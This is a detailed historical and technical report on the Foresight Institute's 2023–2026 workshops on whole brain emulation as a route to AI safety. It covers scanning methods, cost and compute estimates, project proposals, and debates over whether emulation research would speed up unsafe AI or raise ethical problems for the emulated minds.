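# The Foresight Institute's workshops on brain emulation as a route to AI safety, 2023 to 2026

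## Brain emulation and the interest of AI safety researchers before May 2023

Whole brain emulation (WBE), also called uploading, is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain in software. Given the same inputs, the copy would behave in essentially the same way as the original, with the same memories and skills. No one has yet emulated a human brain. AI safety researchers took up the idea because of the alignment problem. They expect someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and they worry that its builders will not know how to make it pursue what people intend and value. A software mind copied from a person would start out with that person's values.

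The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, has held workshops on this possibility since May 2023. Foresight has given its founding year as 1986 and, in its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), as 1987. It supports fields that it considers too ambitious for older institutions, including molecular nanotechnology, space exploration, AI and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from a brain, send signals into it, or both. It funds fellowships, prizes, small awards for projects that workshop participants propose and, since August 2023, a grant program.

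### Scan, translate, simulate

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the standard technical account of emulation, is a roadmap that breaks the task into three steps. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote it after a two-day workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007. Anders Sandberg later co-chaired Foresight's first workshop, and a group at Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, plans a revised roadmap.

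A laboratory first has to scan the brain. It preserves the tissue, cuts it into pieces that a microscope can handle, and images all of it in enough detail to follow the thinnest axons. Axons are the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, and the thinnest can be 50 nanometres across or less. The consensus in 2007 was that the scan would need a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres.

Software then has to translate the images into a model. It traces each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses where cells connect, and identifies the cell types. The resulting map of neurons and synapses is called a connectome. A connectome alone cannot be simulated, because it does not specify how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers have to estimate those values from the scan, a problem known as structure-to-function translation. The last step, simulation, is to run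 the finished model on a large enough computer, connected to a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

Sandberg and Bostrom use "emulation" in a stricter sense than "simulation". One system simulates another if, from the same starting point and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the other only if its internal state also changes by the same rule, up to a relabelling of states. A chatbot that has learned to write letters in someone's style would at best be a simulation. Taken literally, the definition of emulation is too strict for any brain model, because even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic and diverge from its copy. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise.

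How much detail such a model needs is an open question. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most of the 2007 participants chose levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons to models that also track electrical currents and the chemistry inside cells. Two thought a coarser model would be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to go as deep as level eight or nine, which include the states of protein complexes. All of this assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level the larger dynamics stop depending on the finer detail. They write that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

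People who hoped for quicker results later distinguished two kinds of emulation. Hi-fi emulation follows the roadmap in combining a detailed scan of the brain's structure with measurements of its function. Lo-fi emulation skips the full scan and trains a machine-learning model on recordings of a person's behaviour or neural activity. By the strict definition above, a lo-fi model may be closer to a simulation.

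### The argument over emulation and AI safety

The 2007 workshop did not cover social consequences, and the roadmap describes AI as a technology that might overtake emulation and as a field that could use emulation's partial results. The safety argument for emulation developed elsewhere, largely at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the great majority thought that emulation would be a safer route to AGI. According to *Reason*, Sandberg predicted at one of the Singularity Summits that humans would be uploaded unless AI arrived first.

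Anna Salamon made the case at greater length in a talk on joint work with her colleague Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She expected a world with emulations to keep changing, because emulated researchers could design AGI too, and faster than biological ones. But she thought that passing through emulation would probably make a controlled transition to AGI more likely, compared with extinction, totalitarianism or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Her main reason was that emulations could provide more time for work on safety. By her figures, the United States built a nuclear bomb four years before the next country. A project with a similar lead in emulation, and the hardware to run its emulations at a thousand times human speed, would have four thousand years of thinking time.

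That number depends on hardware being plentiful, the lead holding, and the people in front spending their centuries on safety. Salamon also suggested testing emulations by repeatedly restarting the same person and observing how they behaved, though she allowed that moral objections might rule this out. Her colleagues also did not take it for granted that a copied human would be trustworthy. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) lists a talk in which Shulman asked whether untrustworthy emulations could help to make trustworthy ones.

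She was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation depends on computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in each also helps people who want to build neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's principles without copying anyone in particular. This is a problem of differential technology development, which Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, explains as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that improve safety. He traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Whether emulation research qualifies depends on whether it speeds up emulation more than neuromorphic AI.

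At a two-day workshop after the Singularity Summit of 2011, the participants' best guess was that humanity should not accelerate brain emulation, even though they put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch arrived first. Timing was the deciding factor, because they thought a push on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that sooner was worse. They admitted many shortcomings in how they had collected the estimates. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote up the results, which readers of the forum LessWrong criticized in detail in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*

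One reader on the forum objected that emulation would not change the odds much, because the developers of unsafe AGI would gain as much extra thinking time as the safety researchers. The reply was that safe AGI is much harder to build, so safety researchers need an enormous advantage in a race among biological humans but might need only a small one in a race for emulation. Another reader doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first, as the workshop expected, because you can have good model neurons, just as you can have transistors, without knowing how to build a mind from them. Someone answered that the brain is a working example of how to put neurons together.

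Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the best-known version of the spillover worry, that a push for emulation might never produce an emulation and might yield neuromorphic AI instead. Even if the push succeeded and people handled the arrival of emulations safely, a second transition would follow, from emulations to a more powerful AI. In an essay for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom went further, judging that emulation efforts would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before they produced even a distorted human-like mind. He disliked that path because its builders could succeed without understanding what they had built. Eth (2017), who compared the safety of emulation, neuromorphic AGI and AGI designed from the ground up, notes that Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AGI as the least safe of the three. An emulation might be just as opaque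 to its makers, but it would at least have a human's motives.

Much of this depends on how far emulation requires anyone to understand the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had argued that it requires rather little, because an emulator needs only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change, and could have both without knowing how they produce intelligence. If so, emulation research might give AI designers little to borrow. But they conceded that some functional understanding is unavoidable, and they listed AI among the uses of partial results. Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, which suggests that extra money would go to work that AI designers could use. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that no one can reach a whole emulation without first producing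 partial ones, which would be available to AI developers. The Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech BCI and WBE for AI alignment* expresses the hope that emulation will advance the understanding of human nature and so enable alignment, which is in tension with the reassurance that emulation research would give AI designers little to borrow.

The disagreement persisted in March 2019, when Carboncopies held an online workshop. Its founder, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, asked three guests whether emulation would ease the danger from AI or add to it. Wiley, who was on the foundation's board, summarised their answers in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019). Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations that study existential risk, doubted that people could use emulation to keep up with AI, and compared the project to helping horses compete with cars. He also worried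 that if an emulation became more capable by giving up part of its humanity, emulation could set off the runaway growth that people fear from AGI. Sandberg and Koene concluded that emulation research would not necessarily help AI much, since it could concentrate on copying low-level processes. Ben Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog AI project, called emulation a terrible way to make self-improving AI and preferred to engineer such AI. In Wiley's summary, none of the three guests proposed a crash program to bring emulation forward.

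### The neurotechnology workshop of January 2023

Foresight's involvement began with a wider question. At its Vision Weekend in Paris in November 2022, participants decided that neurotechnology of every kind, meaning tools for understanding the brain, altering its function or connecting to it, deserved a closer look as a help with alignment. Sixteen researchers and specialists met for two hours the following January. Lisa Thiergart (2023), an alignment researcher, posted the write-up, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, on 22 May, the day Foresight's first emulation workshop opened. The group sorted its ideas into six routes:

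- **Extracting human knowledge with BCIs.** AI systems would train on brain recordings as well as text and images, in the hope that the recordings hold values and intentions that people do not write down.
- **Enhancing people.** Better cognition, or direct communication between brains, would help researchers to solve alignment sooner.
- **Understanding how people form values.** If the brain has innate machinery for moral reasoning, engineers could build something like it into AGI.
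- **Cyborgism.** People and AI systems would think in close combination, so that people could convey their preferences more precisely.
- **Whole brain emulation.** Emulations would inherit human values and could compete with AGI, or a team of them could work on alignment.
- **BCIs as a reward signal.** An AI would learn from measurements of people's well-being, or from their neural reactions to actions that it proposed.

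Participants then ranked the routes by development time, cost, feasibility and impact on alignment, with one breakout group for each measure. To keep the measures separate, the group ranking impact had to assume that every route would succeed, and the group ranking time had to assume that neuroscience would go very well. The routes ranked highest for impact were also ranked the least feasible and the slowest. Cyborgism was the exception, since participants expected it to be slow and difficult without a correspondingly large benefit. Nobody joined the cost group, so the organisers quickly filled in those ranks themselves and told readers to treat them with caution.

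Two hours of ranking by sixteen people is weak evidence about any of these technologies, but the pattern raised an obvious difficulty for emulation, which participants counted among the most uncertain routes. Spending all available resources on one expensive, uncertain technology might get it finished before AGI, or might produce nothing. The write-up concludes in favour of exploring many routes at once.

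Hardware was the main reason for doubt about timing. One of the write-up's contributors explained in the comments that the number of neurons scientists can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, going from 10,000 neurons, a generous starting figure, to the human brain's hundred billion would take about 23 doublings, or 170 years. The comment gives the date as 2104, which does not match its own figures. Electrodes also kill cells, and a Utah array, a common implant, destroys about 200 neurons for each one it records. An emulation project that relied on scanning preserved tissue would avoid this obstacle, but the other routes mostly need measurements from living people.

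### Shorter forecasts

None of this had seemed urgent while AGI looked distant. In his 2014 essay, Bostrom cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Emulation looked even further off. The question-and-answer page *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median date for the technology as 2064. By spring 2023, language models had improved so quickly that many people had changed their estimates. In *Alignment Perspectives @ WBE Workshop 2023*, Thiergart told the May meeting that she had cut her estimate of the time left before dangerous AI from ten years to five.

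Shorter AGI forecasts weakened the argument that had settled the matter in 2011. If AGI is coming soon anyway, hurrying emulation can bring it forward by less, and there is more reason to want an alternative. The shorter forecasts also left much less time to develop emulation. Allison Duettmann, Foresight's president, wrote in the institute's report that the change had led some people to ask whether a concerted effort could speed emulation up enough to matter, provided that AGI was not too close and the hurry created no new dangers. She and Sandberg invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire for 22 and 23 May 2023 to work on the question.

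## The 2023 workshop: the case for speeding up emulation and the doubts raised

The workshop met outside Oxford, with the Future of Humanity Institute as co-host. The guests included neuroscientists, AI safety researchers, an OpenAI employee, the economist Robin Hanson, and people from companies and foundations that want to map or preserve brains. The Foresight Institute's published agenda set aside Monday for short talks and Tuesday for working groups to come up with projects. Duettmann and Sandberg gave the meeting four objectives: to review the technology, outline the steps to a full emulation, judge whether a larger effort could shorten them, and look for strategic, ethical or safety reasons not to try.

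### The argument and its conditions

The strategy under discussion was to have emulations running by the time anyone could build an unaligned AGI. The Foresight Institute made the plan depend on three conditions:

1. AGI is not extremely close.
2. A concerted effort can speed up emulation significantly.
3. The speed-up does not introduce other risks or ethical problems.

The speed-up needed depends on when AGI arrives, which nobody planning such a project knows. Sandberg's median date for emulation was 2064, so if AGI were ten years away, a project would have to fit about forty years of expected progress into ten. Thiergart forecast dangerous AI in five years, which would halve the time available.

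The condition about risk is more sensibly read as requiring that the speed-up not add more danger than it removes. Taken literally, it would be impossible to meet, because any technology this powerful brings some new danger. The argument also rests on the assumptions that an emulation would share human values, which was discussed at the 2024 workshop, and that it would be capable and cheap enough to matter, which several of the 2023 talks gave reasons to doubt.

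Sandberg asked in the title of his talk whether emulation and AI were a match made in heaven, a race between tortoise and hare, or a case of too little, too late. He saw slow but significant progress since his 2008 roadmap and thought some areas were ready to be sped up, but he still considered interpreting brain scans a serious difficulty. Other speakers were bolder. Most of the figures that follow are rough numbers from Foresight's short summaries of their talks.

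### Scanning every synapse

The shortest timetable came from Robert McIntyre, chief executive of the brain preservation company Nectome. In *AGI Risks & WBE Opportunities*, McIntyre (2023) discussed uploading a human brain within five years, by 2028. He thought a laboratory could scan the brain's fine anatomy, including every synapse, in one year for less than $100 million.

His optimism rested on transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. They had learned the structure of human language, and McIntyre suggested they could also learn what he called the structural language of the brain. He wanted the process from image to simulation to be fully differentiable, meaning software could trace an error in the finished model back through every step and adjust all the steps together. He wanted to practise on simpler brains first. To capture how a brain changes as it learns,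 he proposed transformers with an unlimited context window, so that the model could draw on everything since the upload. Memories from before and after the upload might then differ in kind.

McIntyre's price looks very low compared with an estimate for the mouse. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain at $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and another $7–21 billion for people to check the software's tracing. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons, so McIntyre's figure implies a cost per neuron a few thousand times lower than Wellcome's for imaging alone. Better machine learning could plausibly remove most of the checking, which makes up most of Wellcome's estimate, but it would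 not remove the cost of the microscopes.

A complete map of synapses might also leave out much of how neurons influence one another. Barry Bentley, a bioengineering researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, made this case in *Extrasynaptic Interactions Between Neurons* (2023) using *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers have recorded activity across the whole animal and compared it with the wiring. According to Bentley, synapses joined only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity was correlated.

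Foresight published that number without citing the underlying study or giving the threshold for calling two neurons correlated. It also gave no baseline. Most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them, even in a worm, so chance alone would produce a low percentage. Two neurons without a direct synapse can also fire together through synaptic signals alone, if a third neuron drives both or a chain of synapses links them.

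Bentley's molecular evidence is more direct. He reported that most neurotransmitter receptors in the worm are on cells that receive no synapse from the cells producing the transmitter. Those receptors would have little function unless the transmitter reached them some other way. If the same holds for people, a scan that records only synapses would miss some of the brain's communication, although the worm evidence does not show how much of a human mind depends on it.

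Niccolò Zanichelli, a student at the University of Parma, raised a broader doubt. He agreed that machine learning had transformed connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their connections, and that software could now reconstruct brain tissue at nanometre scale. But he doubted that either a static map or recordings through a BCI would be enough to reconstruct a human brain faithfully. He thought the field lacked a principled way to compare models and predict how each would fail. An emulation might talk normally but lack some capacity that its makers never tested. Without a theory of which details matter, they might not notice the loss or know which part of the scan caused it.

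### Dalrymple's plan for a ten-year deadline

David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, asked which methods could meet a ten-year deadline. Dalrymple (2023), in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines*, ruled out two familiar ones. These were neural dust (tiny implanted sensors that send data by ultrasound) used alone, and electron microscopy with a stain for lipids, the fatty molecules that make up most of a cell's membrane.

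He gave his reasons later that year in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue with Sandberg, Thiergart and the forum member jacobjacob (davidad is Dalrymple's online name). He began with a standard argument about speed. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond more quickly still. In that time a chemical can diffuse across the gap at a synapse but not much further, so the rest of fast thought must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, so the information processing must happen in membranes and synapses, and a scanner can ignore most of the brain's other chemistry.

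Dalrymple thought a scanner needs to record more than the shapes of the membranes and the pattern of connections, though many people conclude that these are enough. His reason was that proteins embedded in the membrane convert incoming neurotransmitters into electrical signals, shape those signals, and release transmitters at the other end. He bet that at least dozens of kinds of these proteins behave differently enough to matter, and he thought the brain stores much of what it remembers in the relative densities of receptors at its synapses. A lipid stain shows where a membrane is but not which proteins are in it.

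He proposed expansion microscopy instead, which swells preserved tissue in a gel until its fine detail is visible under an ordinary light microscope. Antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes would mark chosen proteins. Machines would slice the tissue and distribute it among light-sheet microscopes, which would photograph it by illuminating one thin layer at a time.

To learn how to interpret the pictures, researchers would also experiment on slices of human brain and on organoids, small clumps of human neural tissue grown in a laboratory. An organoid can be thin enough for researchers to record all its cells firing while it is alive. They would then preserve and scan the same organoid, and train an AI to predict the recorded activity from the scan. If that worked, the AI could fill in the missing parameters for a brain whose activity was never recorded.

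Dalrymple was about 70% confident that membrane proteins would be a blocker. The difficulty is telling enough of them apart with a limited number of dye colours. He suggested that a laboratory might repeatedly wash out one set of tags and apply another, if the tissue could survive it. Alternatively, chemists might join several dyes into a single multicoloured tag, though he admitted that chemistry was his weak subject.

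Asked for a cost estimate in the dialogue, he worked one out from a few numbers:

- The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, and elevenfold expansion in each direction turns this into about 1.9 cubic metres.
- One light-sheet microscope covers roughly 10,000 cubic microns a second, so the job takes about 190 trillion microscope-seconds.
- To finish in ten years, the project needs around 600,000 microscopes.
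- At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

This leaves out research, staff and operations. Jacobjacob quoted a price of about $500 billion for the whole plan, spread over fifteen years, which would miss the ten-year deadline. Sandberg pointed out that mass production would make the microscopes cheaper. If the price fell by a fifth with each doubling of output, the last microscopes would cost about 1.4% as much as the first. Dalrymple also estimated $3 billion for the X-ray approach that Logan Collins presented at the workshop, but X-rays cannot distinguish many kinds of protein. They would be enough only if receptor densities could be predicted from a synapse's size and the cell's shape.

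Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, were another possible gap. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, complained in *Simulating the Other Half of the Brain* (2023) that earlier speakers had overlooked them, although they make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. Jolivet said that glia contribute to the brain's computation, do many different jobs and change their structure over time, and that nobody had adequate computational models of them.

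Later work supports him on their importance. Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Glial Interactions*, describe how astrocytes, the most common glial cells, modulate synapses. Some computational models of astrocytes do exist. BCAM, the Basque Center for Applied Mathematics, describes a 2022 model of working memory in which astrocytes change how synapses transmit signals. EBRAINS's *New model brings astrocytes into large-scale brain simulations* describes a framework for including them in large simulated networks. Neither is close to a full account of what glia do.

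In the dialogue, Dalrymple put the chance that glia would be a blocker at about 30%. He reasoned that any computation glia do probably also depends on their membrane proteins, and that glia lie inside the volume a project has to scan anyway. Sandberg thought simulating glia might take a lot of memory but less processing, because they seem to work slowly compared with neurons.

Slow brain processes are a problem for the whole plan, because the argument from reaction times covers only what a brain does in a second or two. Readers of the dialogue objected that the thinking they cared about takes minutes, hours or weeks and involves lasting changes to the brain. One reader cited evidence that some learning in *C. elegans* happens in protein circuits inside single neurons and takes several hours. Dalrymple replied that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or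 form memories. He said such an upload might still be useful if hard problems can be split into small pieces for separate workers to solve, but he was very unsure that they can. He also thought that even an upload that could learn would not save the world, which was part of why he had stopped pursuing uploading.

That is a large concession from someone who had called his proposal the first concrete plan he had seen that might work before 2040. An uploaded mathematician who could not form lasting memories might still be useful. But another reader objected that GPT-4 already handled tasks that need no new learning, so the upload would lack the ability that would have made it worth having.

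### Fitting the model and running it

Randal Koene of Carboncopies thought that people who wanted emulation sooner should worry less about collecting data and more about how to use it. He prioritized system identification, which means working out from measurements what rules and values govern a system. Each neuron has its own unknown parameters, so the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as you add neurons. Small errors also accumulate, so a model can behave wrongly as a whole even when every neuron is nearly right.

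Koene's remedies were to agree on measures of success in advance, hold back data for testing, and begin with simulated neural systems where researchers already know the right answer. Dmitri Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation gave another reason to test early. He argued that neurons act as feedback controllers, adjusting the system they belong to, whereas standard models treat them as only passing signals forward. If he is right, a project that fits standard neuron models to a scan would estimate parameters for the wrong equations.

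Sandberg warned in the dialogue that biological models have so many adjustable parameters that a bad one can fit the data very well, so a team could tune it endlessly without learning what it had left out. He suspected that the most plausible obstacle to Dalrymple's plan was the lack of a working loop between living tissue, scans and simulations. Thiergart noted that groups had been trying to upload *C. elegans* for more than ten years without finishing, though with few people and little money. The worm has only 302 neurons, so the failure to upload it so far makes a five-year plan for a human brain hard to justify.

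Michael Andregg, a co-founder of Fathom Radiant, which was building optical computers for AI, was fairly optimistic about running a working model if someone produced one. *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (Andregg, 2023) divided the requirement into memory to hold the model, processors to update it, and interconnects to carry signals between processors. He thought most estimates neglected the interconnects. Networking equipment cost about $10 for each gigabit per second, so a machine whose parts exchanged a million gigabits per second would need $10 million of it. He expected the requirements to fall over the next five to ten years.

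Communication between chips is a particular problem for brain emulation because a brain's connections run in so many directions. In a language model, one layer passes a compact set of numbers to the next, so the model is fairly easy to spread over several chips. An emulated neuron may have to send signals to thousands of others, many of them on different chips.

Andregg's optimism depended on a circuit-level simulation being enough. A reader of the dialogue used the 2008 roadmap's estimates to calculate how many emulations the world's computers could run at different levels of detail, assuming they could perform 10²² operations per second in total. If a network of simple spiking neurons is enough, they could run fewer than 10,000. At the next level of detail, which includes the electrical behaviour within each cell, they could run one at most. Both levels fall within the range that most participants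 in the 2007 workshop had expected to need.

Another reader estimated that one emulation would take 300,000 times the processing power of GPT-4, then conceded that he had overstated the number of synapses by a factor of ten. By his corrected figure, the hardware for one emulation would still cost about $3 billion. These are guesses by forum commenters, and chips improve. But Salamon's argument for emulation depended on a large team running at a thousand times human speed, and by these estimates such a team would be too expensive unless the coarsest models work.

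### Whether emulations could compete with AGI

People want emulation either to continue their own lives or to have uploaded minds do useful work. In *WBE: The Economic Parity Challenge* (2023), Jacob Cannell of the computing company Vast.ai argued that, for the second purpose, an emulation must cost no more in total than AGI. He divided the total into the costs of scanning, imaging and running, and compared the cost of imaging with that of training an AGI, since you pay for both before you have a mind that can work.

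One scanned brain would be enough to supply many workers, which helps the case for emulation. Hanson told the workshop that in an economy of cheap emulations, most would be copies of the most productive humans. An expensive scan could then pay for itself, although every copy would still need hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay whose writer used the AI model Claude to make estimates, argues that scanning a human brain is feasible but will always be a large physical undertaking. It argues that this puts emulation at a disadvantage, because AI training has no equivalent of cutting up and imaging a brain.

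McIntyre's $100 million might pass Cannell's test, while Dalrymple's $120 billion for microscopes would pass only if AGI were also enormously expensive. A government or philanthropist could pay more than the market would for the sake of safety. That might produce a few emulated alignment researchers, but companies could still build cheaper AGI in the meantime. Emulation would have to deliver its benefit quickly, or someone would have to hold the AGI developers back.

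### What people would owe an emulation

Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, asked the workshop to consider the interests of the emulations. Alignment is about making AI go well for humans. Long thought people were neglecting AI welfare, which is about making it go well for the AI systems, some of which might soon deserve moral consideration. It is hard to tell whether most of them do, because there is no settled account of consciousness, and consciousness may not be the only thing that matters morally. He regarded emulations as an easy case because they resemble humans closely enough that we can treat them as conscious and as beings whose interests matter.

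This makes the safety plan harder to carry out ethically. The plan requires minds that people can copy, speed up, test and put to work on problems their makers choose, but Long's argument implies that these minds would have much the same moral claims as the people they came from. Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a general form of this conflict in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They argue that developers ought to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration, but that avoiding both at once would be extremely challenging.

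Hanson's forecast describes what might happen without special protection. His emulations live without pain, hunger or disease, in beautiful virtual bodies, and work long hours for subsistence wages. He judged that world more favorably than many people would.

The workshop's participants also worried about failed uploads, security breaches that would expose a person's mind, cruelty to virtual laboratory animals, and invasive procedures on human subjects. They wanted standards for recognizing sentience in nonhuman beings. Consent would be an issue before any of this, because the scanning methods under discussion destroy the brain. One reader of the dialogue expected the volunteers to be unusual people, possibly dangerous fanatics. Others answered that astronauts and mountaineers accept serious risks, and that someone about to die of cancer would have little to lose. But a failed attempt could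 be worse than death if it left a damaged mind running. The tests Koene wanted would therefore protect the emulation as well as the people relying on it.

### Whether the research would speed up unsafe AI

Foresight's report acknowledges the older worry that emulation research would speed up other kinds of AI. It also lists possible benefits for safety, such as better ways to supervise AI systems and new kinds of feedback for training them. Thiergart recommended keeping technical insights confidential but hoped people would find careful ways to share them.

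*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, written after the workshop, gives the fullest account of the danger. It argues that some of a brain's many parts and processes are much easier to copy than others, and that researchers will copy the easy ones first. A partial emulation could be useful to AI developers without resembling a person. Even an accurate long-term model of one neuron might be enough if it showed how neurons learn. But human values probably depend on nearly all the parts working together. The post concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that most projects that make any progress will end up in that range.

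The supporting evidence is thin. The post concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience into AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience not having progressed very far yet. That may be true, but then the historical record can hardly count against the theory. The more concrete evidence is Flourish, a company that the post says has $500 million and employs a neuroscientist who wants to find the brain's core algorithm. Companies like that would certainly use an emulation project's methods if they could.

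People who want to keep emulation research going have suggested several ways around the problem:

- **Copy without understanding.** A project could scan and run a brain without extracting any general principles. The post replies that a purely mechanical copy would not work in practice, and that tools for copying a brain can also copy a small piece of cortex.
- **Keep it secret.** One well-funded project could do everything in isolation and publish nothing until it succeeded. The post doubts that anyone could prevent leaks over so many years of work.
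- **Leave out learning.** An emulation of the brain's electrical activity alone would not reveal how neurons learn. But it would probably be accurate only for seconds, and the post considers it no more useful than a modern language model.
- **Map the wiring only.** A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy agreed with most of it but thought connectomics was beneficial, and was enthusiastic about some projects of that kind.

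Mapping seems the best of these options, since a wiring diagram does not by itself show how neurons learn. Such a diagram is also only part of an emulation, so stopping there means giving up the original plan.

Partial results might help safety too. *Digital people could make AI safer* argues that emulation has only a small chance of arriving before AGI, but predicts that the neuroscience will be useful sooner, for example by improving brain-computer interfaces. This supports funding some neuroscience more strongly than it supports racing to emulate a whole brain.

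The plans McIntyre and Dalrymple presented in Oxfordshire both relied on machine learning to supply what a scan leaves out, which was much of the reason their timetables were so short. A more specific objection in the post is that it is easier to train a model until it works than until it works the way a human brain does. An emulation patched this way could behave like the original person for half a minute and then drift into something less human. Thiergart raised a similar worry in the dialogue, that a large network trained directly on neural activity might imitate people in familiar situations but behave unpredictably in new ones.

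Dalrymple agreed about imitation but thought that a detailed scan was different. He argued that if the data cover the whole physical system that produces the behaviour, researchers can deduce what the brain would do, and the tendencies of the learning software stop mattering. That is a good answer if the scan determines nearly everything, but with the gaps that Bentley, Jolivet and Koene described, it would not. Researchers on a faster project would have to guess more, which would leave less reason to trust that their emulation shared human values.

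### Opinions on AGI, and the practical obstacles

In an informal survey, workshop participants estimated how likely AGI was within 2, 5, 10 and 20 years. Their answers varied, with a trend toward taking short timelines seriously, but Foresight published no percentages. This concern about short timelines is not surprising among people who had accepted an invitation to discuss emulation as a response to AI. Participants also disagreed about whether a single dominant AGI or many competing ones would emerge. They feared misuse, extinction, a loss of human agency, AI-supported totalitarianism, the permanent entrenchment of bad values, and large-scale suffering.

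They were more specific about what was holding emulation back. Funders preferred short-term scientific goals, and universities tended to sideline risky work, which made recruitment hard. Small interdisciplinary teams existed, but emulation would probably need a large organisation with a shared plan. The work would resemble a very expensive engineering project more than ordinary research, because it would aim to reproduce a brain in detail, not necessarily to explain it.

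Many neuroscientists also regarded emulation as science fiction. The Human Brain Project, a billion-dollar European effort, had damaged the field's credibility, and novels and films mostly portrayed uploading as a nightmare. Some participants thought more hopeful fiction would help. More of them agreed that the 2008 roadmap should be updated. The group sketched the new version's audience and chapters and planned to publish it at the 2024 workshop.

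## The 2023 workshop: eight project proposals and three small awards

On the second day, participants formed working groups around the topics that had looked most promising in the talks. Each group presented a project proposal, with a list of people who might lead the work, advise on it or fund it. Many people were on more than one list, and Andregg was on three. Participants then voted for the project they found most promising, and Foresight gave the top three projects $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

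Six thousand dollars could not pay for any of the experiments, so the winners planned to spend it on preparation. In *What Do We Do To Develop These Projects?*, Duettmann likewise advised a group that did not win to write a detailed proposal and specifications, which its members could do over Zoom, before worrying about initial funding.

The table lists the proposals in order of votes, with the budgets and durations that the Foresight Institute published.

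| Proposal | Aim | Budget | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative Analysis of Static Neuroimaging Modalities | Survey the methods for imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins | $5,000–50,000 | 4–6 months |
| Minimum Emulation NextUp | Emulate a simple nervous system, measure the error, scale up | $550,000 with a partner laboratory; just under $1 million plus building costs without one | About a year to a proof of concept |
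| Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Alignment | Try many uses of BCIs at once and keep the best | Under $1 million per experiment | Under 6 months for the first experiments |
| The Neural Pretty-Printer | Turn artificial networks into imitation brain scans, then reconstruct them | $750,000 | 6 months |
| Minimum Viable Upload Search | Find the simplest organism or slice of tissue worth uploading | About $50,000 (uncertain) | 6 months (uncertain) |
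| Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads | Build a model of one mouse from recordings of its life | About $10 million | Not given |
| ML Analogue for Recovering Function | Damage artificial networks and try to restore what they did | Not given | 1–6 months or more |
| Holistic Computational Framework for the Brain | Model the brain with glia and non-synaptic signals included | $3 million for a first attempt | 50 years for the complete model |

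Two entries are uncertain because Foresight appears to have mixed up its summaries. The summary of the Minimum Viable Upload Search starts with removing information from artificial neural networks, which was the subject of the ML Analogue proposal, then switches to the search for a simple organism. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 6, Part 2*, the page for the recorded talk, describes only the organism search. The $50,000 and six months could belong to either project. The organism search and Minimum Emulation NextUp are best treated as one plan, because the same people presented both and the description of the second-place award combines them.

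### Comparing ways to scan a brain

McIntyre's price for scanning a human brain differs from the one Dalrymple later worked out by a factor of more than a thousand. According to the Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 2*, the winning group wanted to compare the competing methods' resolution, speed and cost, how many kinds of molecule each could tag, and how well the samples held up. It would also look at barcoding, which gives each neuron its own combination of labels. Software could then recognise an axon by its labels instead of following it through every slice, so the images might not need to be as sharp.

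A project could use a good survey to decide which scanner to invest in, but the survey would not show whether anyone could turn the scan into a working model. The $3,000 was for a follow-up workshop where members would write the report.

The survey probably became a May 2024 preprint. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) compares the speed and price of methods that can identify every synapse. Its connection to the award is inferred from the topic and the names, since Logan Collins and Todd Huffman both belonged to the imaging group.

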